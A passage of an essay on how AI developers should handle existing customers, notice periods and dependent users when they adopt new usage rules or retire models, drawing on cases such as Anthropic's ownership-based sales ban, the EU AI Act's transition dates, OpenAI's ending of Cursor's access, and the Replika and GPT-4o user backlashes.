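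Google may still have been right to leave Maven. Its later reversal doesn't change how good its reasons were in 2018, and the reversal may have been the mistake. Some harms are also bad enough that preventing them for even a year would justify the cost. How long a rule will last matters more for a developer that is about to make customers spend money on leaving. It should first decide whether it would keep the rule after a change of government, or when a competitor takes the business.

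Reversals also make later commitments less believable. A customer that expects a developer to change its mind may put off moving, and the developer will have trouble convincing its own staff that the next promise is different. According to Nolan, close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal, a number that later grew to about a thousand. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told her that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good" and now feared that their work would hurt people. Biddle (2026) reported in October, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, had resigned over the military contracts. People had relied on Google's pledge much as customers rely on contract terms, and Google couldn't exempt them from its reversal.

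Google can reply that it had warned everyone, since its original principles ended with the words "this list may evolve". But developers use similar wording to tell customers that they had no right to count on the old terms. If that wording is enough to deny customers an exemption, then the public can't hold the developer to its new commitment either. A developer that wants the public to rely on its promises should take its customers' reliance seriously too.

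### Microsoft sets a date

When Microsoft began phasing out emotion inference in 2022, it gave existing customers an extra year but stopped new sign-ups immediately, so nobody could rush to join before the cutoff. Microsoft's doubts about the science applied just as much to existing customers, so only the disruption caused by a faster change could justify the extra year.

As with face recognition, Microsoft made existing customers apply to keep using Custom Neural Voice, which produces lifelike synthetic speech that someone could use for impersonation. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*, they would lose access if Microsoft didn't approve them by 30 June 2023. This seems to me better than an outright exemption, because existing customers get more time but still need approval.

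Microsoft made an accessibility exception for its Seeing AI app because of what the app does for people with impaired sight. The same reason would apply to an app Microsoft built next year, so the exception isn't grandfathering. Microsoft also controls the app, so it didn't have to trust a customer to stay within the exception.

### Anthropic sets none

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) mentions no transition period or exemption for existing customers.

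Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would train competing models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. If that fear was justified, a long transition would have been self-defeating, since a customer can copy a lot of outputs in a year. Anthropic also presented the change as closing a loophole, because its terms already forbade use in China but companies had been getting around this through subsidiaries elsewhere.

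A subsidiary set up to evade the old rule has no claim to an exemption. But the new rule also covers, for example, a Singapore software company that has a Chinese parent but bought access openly and used it for bookkeeping. Such a company had little reason to expect the rule. TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first time a major US AI firm had publicly barred customers for their foreign ownership. The company could comply only by changing its owner. Anthropic could have given customers like this a month or two of closely monitored access. But it would have had to work out which ones were harmless, and it had justified the rule by arguing that it couldn't tell.

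The rule was expensive for Anthropic too, with a possible effect on revenue that TRT Afrika put in the hundreds of millions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) linked the decision to the leadership's wish to keep the technology from China's military and intelligence services, and the company's willingness to risk that revenue is some evidence that it believed its own reasons. Enforcement has been difficult. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* described services that relay requests through overseas accounts, which Anthropic tries to catch by checking signs such as a computer's time zone.

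### How the EU treats older AI systems

The EU faced the same choice on a much larger scale when it wrote its AI Act, which applies to systems and models already in use. It changed several of the dates in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). These are the ones now in force:

| What was already on the market | Treatment |
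|---|---|
| Any system used for a prohibited practice | No exemption. Most bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The newest, on sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems generating synthetic media or text, released before 2 August 2026 | Had to meet the duty to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
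| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring or education, released before 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, released before 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a design change |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, released before 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

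The EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, until August 2027 to meet the same obligations as newer ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. This is often called grandfathering, though the exemption is temporary. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* used the word and called the provision sensible because compliance takes significant time and effort.

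High-risk systems in private hands come closest to a permanent exemption, and they create the same problem as the old power plants. A company that sells hiring software can avoid the new requirements as long as it makes no significant design changes, so it has a reason to put off improvements. The long delay also means a provider could launch a system just before the deadline and keep selling it for years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* noted that the 2026 amendments clarified who benefits from this grace period. When the European Commission proposed them, it explained that if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider could keep supplying more units of the same type and model.

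EU legislators had to win votes and wait for unfinished technical standards, so a developer needn't copy every compromise they made, but two of their choices are worth adopting. They gave no extra time to those already engaged in practices they considered intolerable. They were also stricter with systems meant for public authorities, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere.

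### What should decide the matter

Whether to exempt existing customers should depend first on how severe the harm is. If a use threatens lives or does irreversible damage, customers shouldn't get extra time because they signed before the rule, although people who depend on the service may still need a safe way to move off it. If the harm is real but limited, the developer should usually set a date when the exemption ends. If the rule expresses the developer's own values and protects nobody in particular, the developer can let existing contracts run out.

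The developer should also consider how much of the customer's term remains. Maven's nine months made for a modest exception, but an exemption lasting nine years would have made the principle meaningless. The developer should count only the term that the customer has already paid for or committed to, excluding optional renewals. It should also freeze the exempt deployment, so that the customer can't add users or extend the forbidden feature to new purposes while its competitors are barred from using it.

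Foreseeability is the hardest factor to judge. A customer that could have foreseen the rule could have signed a shorter contract or built a product that didn't depend on the feature. But the developer could usually foresee it too, and often sooner. If it sold a two-year contract while its own policy team was drafting the ban, it has little basis for blaming the customer. In that case I would still refuse a long exemption, because the people being harmed had no say in either side's planning, but the developer should pay more of the cost of leaving.

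The call-centre company has fourteen months left on a two-year contract, so if the developer adopts its ban in December 2026, the company signed in about February 2026. Microsoft had abandoned emotion inference more than three years earlier, and an EU ban on its use in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, had applied since February 2025. The company operates where the practice is legal, but a buyer of this product should have known that it was controversial, so its claim to the full fourteen months is weak. The developer should set an earlier sunset date and refund the unused fees. It should switch off the scores for staff before those for callers, because managers use the staff scores to judge people's work.

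The developer should keep serving the hospital, but it should do so by writing a medical exception into the rule, as the EU did, and opening it to new customers. If it exempted the hospital for having signed early, it would have to refuse the same tool to a second hospital with the same kind of patients. Under a medical exception, the hospital would have to show that the tool detects distress in patients who can't speak, because the developer banned emotion inference partly over doubts about the science, and those doubts also apply in hospitals.

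The interior ministry has the weakest claim to an exemption. Its officers may use the model's guesses against people in interviews they can't refuse to attend, and someone could lose their liberty because of a mistake. Because the developer can't switch off the ministry's copy, it may be tempted to grant an exemption to avoid a public row over a rule it can't enforce. But that would permit the use that worries the developer most. The developer should refuse the exemption, stop supplying updates for the forbidden use as soon as its contract allows, and decline to renew.

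## How much notice to give, and what contracts and law require

A developer needs to know how much notice its contracts allow or require before it decides how much customers deserve. Two customers with the same product can be entitled to very different notice, depending on which terms they accepted and whether anyone signed them.

### Powers the developer already has

Editing the usage policy is the quickest way to apply a new rule to an existing customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API and its business plans, allow Anthropic to update its terms on 30 days' notice. Posting the new text online is enough to start the notice period, though Anthropic also promises to email people about changes. Under the same terms, changes "will not apply retroactively".

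The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses gives much better protection to customers with an order form signed by both parties. Later policy changes don't apply to that order unless OpenAI makes them to comply with the law or the customer starts using a newer feature. The signed order also overrides the usage policies where they conflict. A customer that ordered through an automated web page gets only 30 days' notice of changes that OpenAI considers material. OpenAI replaced this version on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. But under the wording of the May 2025 version, a customer that signed a two-year order in autumn 2025 should still have the older protection.

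So a signed order can exempt an existing customer from a new rule until renewal, even if nobody at the developer consciously chose to exempt it. If the call-centre company in the invented case had signed on OpenAI's 2025 terms, the new ban on emotion inference would apply to it only at renewal, in fourteen months, compared with about a month under Anthropic's terms.

The developer might prefer to end the contract altogether. Anthropic may do so without giving a reason ("for convenience") on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no such clause, and either side can terminate only if the other becomes insolvent, goes out of business or fails to fix a serious breach within 30 days of a written warning. Under those terms, a developer that wanted to drop a blameless customer would have to negotiate, wait or break the contract.

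Suspending a customer is faster than ending its contract. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the usage policy, and it promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. A developer with these powers could announce a ban on 1 December and switch off the call-centre company on 31 December without ending the contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also allows suspension in a "Security Emergency", which includes a use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm, so it might cover a customer that has broken no rule. OpenAI must then try to keep the suspension narrow.

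A developer that wants to be able to cancel when a customer is taken over needs a change-of-control clause, which lets it do so within a set time after the sale. Otherwise the contract usually continues under the new owner, because the company that signed it still exists after its shares are sold. OpenAI's 2025 agreement even lets a customer transfer the contract to a buyer of substantially all its business, with 30 days' notice. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies has a similar effect to a change-of-control clause for one group of buyers, because its commercial terms incorporate its policy on supported regions.

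### Paying for an early exit

A developer that ends a contract without the right to do so owes damages. These are usually meant to put the customer where it would have been if the developer had honored the contract, but they cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they signed. That limit goes back to the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The customer must also take reasonable steps to reduce its losses, such as looking for another supplier.

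Standard AI contracts greatly reduce this. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute service, which are probably the two largest losses for a customer that suddenly has no model. They cap any other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the call-centre company pays $10,000 a month and is ten months into its contract. If it loses $200,000 of business and pays $60,000 extra for a replacement, it could recover neither sum under these terms, and it could claim at most $100,000 for other losses.

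OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap and also excludes lost profits, but neither limit applies to "willful misconduct". If a developer knowingly cuts off a customer it has no right to cut off, the customer could argue that it acted wilfully, though it's uncertain how successful that argument would be. Both companies use California law for most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but can limit them for a pure breach of contract, where the wrongdoer has violated no separate legal duty.

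These caps weaken a common excuse for continuing a harmful use, which is that the developer has a contract to honour. If the worst likely outcome is paying a year's fees, the developer can usually afford to break the contract, and it should do so when the harm is grave. In less serious cases, the caps mean that a customer must rely more on the developer's goodwill than on legal action, because it will have trouble recovering the cost of a sudden exit. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also rules out claims by anyone outside the contract. Under such terms, the patients who use the hospital's distress detector would have no contractual claim, even if the exit harmed them.

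### Broken assurances and US law

The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, even those that comply with a contract's fine print. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Under a test that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. Individuals can't sue under the Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

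A company that honestly plans to keep a service running and later changes its mind may have acted unfairly even if it deceived no one. Orkin, a pest-control company, sold lifetime termite guarantees with a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee for more than 200,000 customers. In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it won customers by promising to keep a model available until a certain date, then dropped the promise once they had built on the model.

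The FTC has also looked at Nest's 2016 remote shutoff of the Revolv hub, a device people had bought to control lights and locks at home. FTC staff were concerned that owners would not have expected the hub to stop working altogether and could not have avoided the loss. They closed the inquiry without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering full refunds. The maker of a toy or hearing aid that depends on a hosted model could be in the same position as Nest if the developer shut the model off.

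Developers should also worry about their assurances to the public. Suppose the invented developer announces that it does not allow emotion inference, but quietly lets the call-centre company continue using it for fourteen months. Someone who chose the developer's chatbot partly because of that announcement was misled. It is hard to predict whether the FTC would take up such a case, since it would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. The developer can easily avoid the problem by publishing the sunset date along with the rule.

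### Notice when developers retire models

Developers often retire old models, so they already have a routine for notifying customers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for image models and specialised variants. It may retire preview models, which it offers for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model.

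| Model | Announced | Shutoff date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| GPT-5, in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
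| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |

Anthropic has shortened its notice period. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* policy normally promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed availability for each model until a set date at least a year after launch. Anthropic still publishes an earliest retirement date for most active models, but now labels these dates tentative.

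OpenAI's policy still includes its six-month promise, but the company has not always kept it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were mainstream models, yet their API customers got only three months' notice, and OpenAI's schedule gives no safety reason. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI also revised the promise in *Deprecations* between August and November 2026. It added image models to the three-month group and removed a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety required a faster shutdown.

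ChatGPT users got far less notice than businesses did. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but left the API unchanged for the time being. It had already removed the model once, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after some paying users asked for more time to move their work. One reason for a shorter notice period is that chat users have no software to rewrite. But they may not learn of a change until the model has gone, whereas companies have engineers who read retirement schedules.

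Even a business can miss the notice that a model is being retired. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but it tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for some of the Claude models they sell. A hospital that bought its distress detector from a software firm that rents the model from Amazon is three steps away from the company making the decision.

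Model retirement schedules are a useful benchmark for how much notice a developer should give when it enforces a new rule. A retired model usually has a successor from the same company, and customers can switch to it by changing a line of code and testing the results. A customer whose use the developer has banned needs more time, because it must find another supplier or redesign its product. But a banned use may also hurt people every day, which is a reason to give less notice, whereas keeping an old model available for another few months usually does little harm.

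Of these precedents, OpenAI's withdrawal of its video models is the closest to giving up a whole product. On 24 March 2026 it announced the end of Sora 2 and the API for generating videos, with no recommended replacement. Customers had six months' notice, the same as if OpenAI had offered them a newer model. OpenAI gave developers using its Assistants API longer, a year, to rewrite their software for a different interface.

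A developer can also give different customers different dates. In May 2026, OpenAI decided to wind down self-service fine-tuning, in which customers train a version of a model on their own examples. It immediately barred organisations that had never used the service, and in July it barred those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers could keep training new versions until 6 January 2027 and use their existing ones until OpenAI retired the underlying models. Ending access first for the customers who rely least on a service seems a good pattern for a phase-out under a new rule.

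### Why European switching rules help little

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, includes rules on switching cloud providers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, noted that these rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them.

The EU's rules, as adopted in 2023, apply when the customer asks to switch providers. A contract can't require the customer to give more than two months' notice. After the notice period, the old provider must help with the move and keep the service running for a transition period, normally of up to 30 days. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, the provider can't charge for the switch.

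European lawmakers wrote the switching rules to stop providers from trapping customers with high fees and awkward file formats, and the rules set no minimum notice for a provider that wants to end the contract. A customer that receives a termination notice could still make a switching request and demand help while the contract lasts. It would probably get its prompts, records and other data, assuming a hosted model counts as one of the "data processing services" the rules cover. It would not get the model, because the law excludes a provider's trade secrets from what the customer may take. Data portability therefore doesn't meet the customer's main need, which is another model that does the job.

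A more relevant part of the Data Act covers contract terms that one business imposes on another. Such a term is presumed unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice, considering whether the other business could find a comparable service. But this part applies to contracts about access to data and its use, so a customer would have to persuade a court that it covers a contract for access to a model.

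Some national laws regulate the supplier's conduct directly. French commercial law makes a business liable for ending an established relationship without written notice that reflects how long the relationship has lasted. Eighteen months' notice is always enough, and a business need not give any if the other side has not met its obligations. A developer that had supplied a French company for several years might therefore owe it much more than the 30 days' notice in the developer's standard terms, although the two sides would probably argue first about whether French law applied.

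### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor. The sale closed in August. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to wind down the contract and proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 76 days later. It would provide no new models in the meantime, including Astra, which it was about to release.

OpenAI gave two examples of why it did not trust the new owner. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX too, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them.

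OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI said it had chosen the latest date it could. Most notice clauses set a minimum, to protect the customer. This one also limited how much notice OpenAI could give, because it would lose its right to cancel on this ground if it let the period pass. The most notice it could give on its own was 76 days. A longer period would have required a written agreement with SpaceX, and OpenAI was leaving because it didn't trust SpaceX.

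Both of OpenAI's examples concern what other Musk companies did before the sale. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's team. That makes the decision look harsh on Cursor, but a new owner can change how a company behaves, and a sworn admission is better evidence than most suppliers have when they judge a buyer. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX makes the competing Grok models. The contract may have been risky, and ending it may also have suited OpenAI's business. An outsider can't tell how much each consideration counted.

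Constantin argued that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together in July, and Cursor already offered it on every plan. Losing OpenAI's models would inconvenience Cursor's users but wouldn't stop the product, so the threat of losing them was unlikely to make SpaceX change its conduct.

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that those users could still connect some OpenAI models to Cursor with their own API keys. Several of Cursor's most convenient features would not work that way, because they depended on access that Cursor arranged. The newsletter blamed the wider habit of building an entire workflow around one supplier reached through one platform. Avoiding that habit is sensible for a programmer choosing tools, but it does not change the supplier's duties.

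OpenAI acknowledged that these developers would suffer most from its decision and said it was ready to go "above and beyond" to support them, but did not say how. The announcement and the August reporting that followed it establish a proposed shutoff date, but don't show that the shutoff happened. By early December SpaceX had renamed Cursor, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

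The best feature of OpenAI's plan was that it treated old and new models differently. Cursor's users kept the tools they already relied on, which gave them time to switch, while SpaceX got no access to the model whose misuse OpenAI feared most.

### When notice helps and when it harms

The case for notice is that people plan around a service and can't replace it overnight, so warning them makes its ending less disruptive. The developer knows about the ending before anyone else and usually chooses the date, so it can easily give that warning. These points are not very controversial, but the argument also depends on the extra time not harming other people more than it helps those who are moving. That condition often fails when the developer is ending the service because of harm.

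A customer can use a notice period to test a replacement, retrain its staff and warn its own users. It can also tell the developer that the rule covers something it shouldn't, such as the hospital's tool. A developer that shuts the tool off before hearing from the hospital learns of the mistake only after patients have suffered. Customers can raise such problems quickly, so even a developer in a hurry can usually wait a few days for replies.

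Notice is much less useful to customers who can't act on it. Six months may be plenty for a bank with its own engineers, but useless to a charity that paid a contractor to build its software and has no money to hire another. OpenAI lets some customers keep using a model on dedicated capacity after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange this through its sales team. The customers who can pay for more time may therefore be the ones who find it easiest to switch. Help with switching to a replacement would often do more for the charity than another month's notice.

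A notice period can also make matters worse. The call-centre company might run three years of archived calls through the stress detector before it loses access, and keep the scores. A customer using a model for fraud will use any warning to hide evidence. In such cases the developer can still give notice, but it should limit the volume of use and turn off bulk processing from the first day. If a customer is deliberately abusing people, the developer should suspend the service first and explain afterwards.

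Notice periods vary widely with the circumstances. The Pentagon allowed six months to phase out Claude in 2026, but some harms require withdrawing a model immediately, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. For cases in between, a rough calculation can help a developer weigh the trade-offs of a longer or shorter notice period.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a banned use does *h* units of harm each day until the shutoff. *D* customers depend on the service, and once they hear the news they move away at random times, with an average of *τ* days. A customer that has not moved when the service ends is stranded, at a cost of *c* units. If the developer gives *N* days' notice, the fraction still there at the end is exp(−*N*/*τ*), so the total harm is:

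*H*(*N*) = *hN* + *cD* exp(−*N*/*τ*)

The first term grows with every day of waiting and the second shrinks. Total harm is lowest when one more day does as much harm as it prevents:

*h* = (*cD*/*τ*) exp(−*N*/*τ*)

Solving for *N* gives the best notice period:

*N* = *τ* ln(*cD*/(*hτ*))

If this comes out negative, the best choice is no notice.

For 1,000 customers who need 30 days on average to move, with *c* = 1 and *h* = 5, the formula gives a notice period of 30 × ln(1,000/150), or about 57 days. By then 850 customers have moved and 150 are stranded. Total harm is about 435 units, compared with 1,000 for an immediate shutoff and about 900 for 180 days' notice. Any notice period between 45 and 75 days keeps total harm within about 6 per cent of the minimum, so avoiding the extremes matters more than choosing the exact date.

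If the harm is 40 units a day, the best notice period is zero. At the start, about 33 customers move each day, so a day's delay saves about 33 units, which is less than the harm it causes.

The developer can also change *τ*. If it lends engineers and writes conversion tools, so that customers need only 15 days on average to move, the best notice period falls to about 39 days and total harm to about 270 units. This reduces harm more than adjusting the date could. But if customers needed 200 days on average, the formula would again give a notice period of zero, because so few would leave each day that waiting would cause more harm than it prevented. That result is better read as a sign that the developer must help customers move, or narrow its rule, than as a reason to strand a thousand customers who had no chance to leave.

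Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Customers don't leave at a steady rate, since many do nothing until the deadline is close. The daily harm may rise if they hurry to use the service while they can, or fall as they leave. If it fell exactly in proportion to the number of customers remaining, a longer notice period would always be better with the first set of numbers, because each departure would end a share of the harm and leave one fewer customer stranded. Treating *h* as constant makes more sense when a few customers do most of the harm and intend to stay until the last day, or when the model itself is dangerous for as long as it runs.

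The most serious omission is who bears each harm. The daily harm might fall on call-centre workers whom managers mark down because of a bad score, while the harm of being stranded falls on their employers. Adding the two together treats the employer's convenience as making up for the worker's injury, even though the workers didn't choose the software and gain nothing from a smooth transition. A developer could count the workers' losses double, which would shorten the notice in the example from 57 days to about 36, and each further doubling would take off another 21. No weight makes the sum suitable for deaths or other irreversible injuries, because some number of software migrations would still outweigh a life.

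The average also doesn't show differences among the 150 customers who haven't moved, who might be firms that ignored four emails or clinics that could not afford to move. So the developer should do the calculation separately for each use where it can, and set a separate date for each. For the call-centre company, it could block archived recordings from the start, turn off the staff scores within days, and keep the caller scores running for another two months while the company rewrites its software.

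## What is owed to people who depend on the service

The developer will notify the hospital in the invented case before ending the service, because the hospital has a contract. The patients whose distress the tool detects have none, and most will never hear about the notice. They are dependents, meaning people who would be hurt if a service ended because they rely on it, whether or not they are the customer.

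The hospital relies on the tool to staff its wards, but it has lawyers, a budget and someone to call at the developer. The nurses have planned their shifts around the tool's alerts and can complain to the hospital. The patients have the most to lose, but they can't speak and may not know the tool exists, so they can do less about it than the nurses or the hospital. With a companion app, the customer and the user are usually the same person, who may rely on the service more personally than any business does.

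### The argument from dependence

The argument for protecting dependents has four premises:

1. People have arranged their lives or work around the service, and losing it would hurt them.
2. The developer encouraged them to do so.
3. The developer can foresee the harm.
4. Anyone who encourages people to rely on a service, and can foresee the harm of ending it, must take reasonable steps to reduce that harm.

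If these hold, the developer must reduce the harm its exit would do, even to people with whom it has no contract.

How much people lose when a service ends depends on what they gave up when it arrived. If a hospital used an AI tool alongside its ordinary ward rounds, switching the tool off returns patients to the care they had before. If the hospital cut the rounds because the tool seemed to make them unnecessary, patients end up worse off than if the developer had never sold it. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of US law, makes a similar distinction for rescuers. Someone who takes charge of a helpless person may be liable for stopping if that leaves the person worse off than when the rescuer stepped in. A developer rarely takes charge of a patient this way, but it should still ask what people stopped doing because its service existed.

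Developers differ in how far they encourage reliance. A company that sells a companion with a name, a memory and a romantic mode has invited attachment, whereas a developer that sells general API access may not know that the hospital's tool exists. But the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we owe special duties to people because they are vulnerable to our choices, whether or not we promised them anything. That fits the patients well, but without some limit it would make a developer answerable for anyone who built anything on its model, including customers who ignored its warnings. A workable compromise is that people's vulnerability obliges the developer to withdraw carefully, and that the more it encouraged them to rely on it, the more of the cost it should pay.

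Human rights due diligence already requires a developer to ask about the people it might harm, and without asking, it can't foresee that harm. Developers of AI companions have little excuse for being surprised after the protests over Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025.

None of this obliges the developer to keep running the service. It could instead protect the people who depend on the service by paying for a replacement or lending staff. The developer would have a duty to stay only if no careful exit were available and dependents would lose more from an exit than the people harmed by the service would gain. Both conditions may hold for a few weeks while a hospital ward hires nurses, but they seldom hold for years, because a developer can usually find or fund a substitute in that time.

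### Comparisons from medicine

Doctors have a strong duty of loyalty to their patients, and medical ethics forbids abandoning them, but it doesn't require a doctor to treat a patient forever. The American Medical Association's code allows a doctor to withdraw from a case, but the doctor must warn the patient early enough for the patient to find another doctor, and must help with the transfer when appropriate.

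The comparison with a doctor handing over a patient fails in two ways. First, a doctor knows the patient and owes that patient particular loyalty, whereas a developer may not know who depends on its service and must also consider the people the service harms. Second, a new doctor usually continues the treatment, while a developer may be ending its service because it thinks the service is bad.

Opioid prescribing is a closer comparison in that respect. In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to stop opioids suddenly in physically dependent patients, after reports of serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. A doctor can be right that a drug does more harm than good and still injure the patient by stopping it overnight. Reducing the dose gradually may not be safe either. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) found 9.3 emergency visits or hospital stays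 for overdose or withdrawal per 100 patient-years after doctors began reducing doses, compared with 5.5 otherwise, although doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already at greater risk. Attachment to a chatbot isn't physical dependence, so these findings can't predict what will happen to its users, but they are a reason to monitor people during a gradual exit.

Retinal implants show how badly an exit can go. Second Sight, an American company, sold implants that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reported that more than 350 people had the implants when the company dropped the technology and nearly went out of business, and that they could no longer count on repairs or upgrades.

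Most AI services are easier to replace than Second Sight's eye implants, which only the company could service and only a surgeon can remove. Second Sight was also short of money, while a developer that leaves on principle can usually afford to help. The closest AI equivalent would be a speech aid or artificial limb that works only with one developer's model. A developer that supplies such a device should agree at the outset who will maintain it if the developer leaves.

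### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika is a companion app whose users often treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The developer strengthened age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide, so chatbots that had flirted with their users now asked to change the subject.

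*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems went from 4 out of 3,072 to 63 out of 9,721, a fivefold increase in their share but still under 1% of posts. The most attached users are probably the most likely to post, and a search for key phrases will miss anyone who suffered without using them.

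On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. The researchers tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold and distant. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn, users averaged 51 if they couldn't return to the old version and 39 if they could. The average was 16 for users who could also go back but whose companion hadn't changed. Being able to go back therefore seems to reduce the loss but not remove it, at least when people imagine the situation.

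Replika might have avoided much of this harm by changing less. The regulator was worried about children and had authority only over Italians' data, yet the company took the feature away from adults everywhere. It also gave no warning, and users reportedly didn't know why the feature had gone or for how long.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was an ordinary replacement with a newer model, not the enforcement of a new commitment, but it produced unusually detailed evidence about how people depend on a general-purpose chatbot. Much of that evidence comes from the protest that began in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model and users adopted the hashtag #keep4o.

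*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days of that protest. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27 per cent described an emotional attachment, and 6 per cent described both. One user said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Another had named their companion Rui, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Of the posts that complained about losing a choice, 28 per cent argued in terms of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. The sample came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have affected these shares.

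*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, running to March 2026. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42 per cent wanted access to the model. About 12 per cent asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or an adequate replacement, and only 1 per cent sought compensation or similar redress. An AI model classified the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still preliminary. Everyone in the sample had used a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, so the figures describe protesters, not ChatGPT users in general. Still, they suggest that a developer can meet one of the most common demands with little effort, by explaining its decisions.

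Before retiring GPT-4o again in February 2026, OpenAI said it had improved the personality and creative abilities of its newer models in response to the protest, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's audience, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. They may also have been those who would find the change hardest, since users with only a mild preference had had six months to switch.

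People disagree about whether the newer models were adequate substitutes. Protesters called them cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that the models' empathy had not changed. It interpreted the backlash as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. But a model can be as empathetic as its predecessor and still lack the manner a user was attached to. De Freitas and colleagues found that users of AI companions expected to mourn slightly more even when asked to imagine an update that only improved their companion's language skills.

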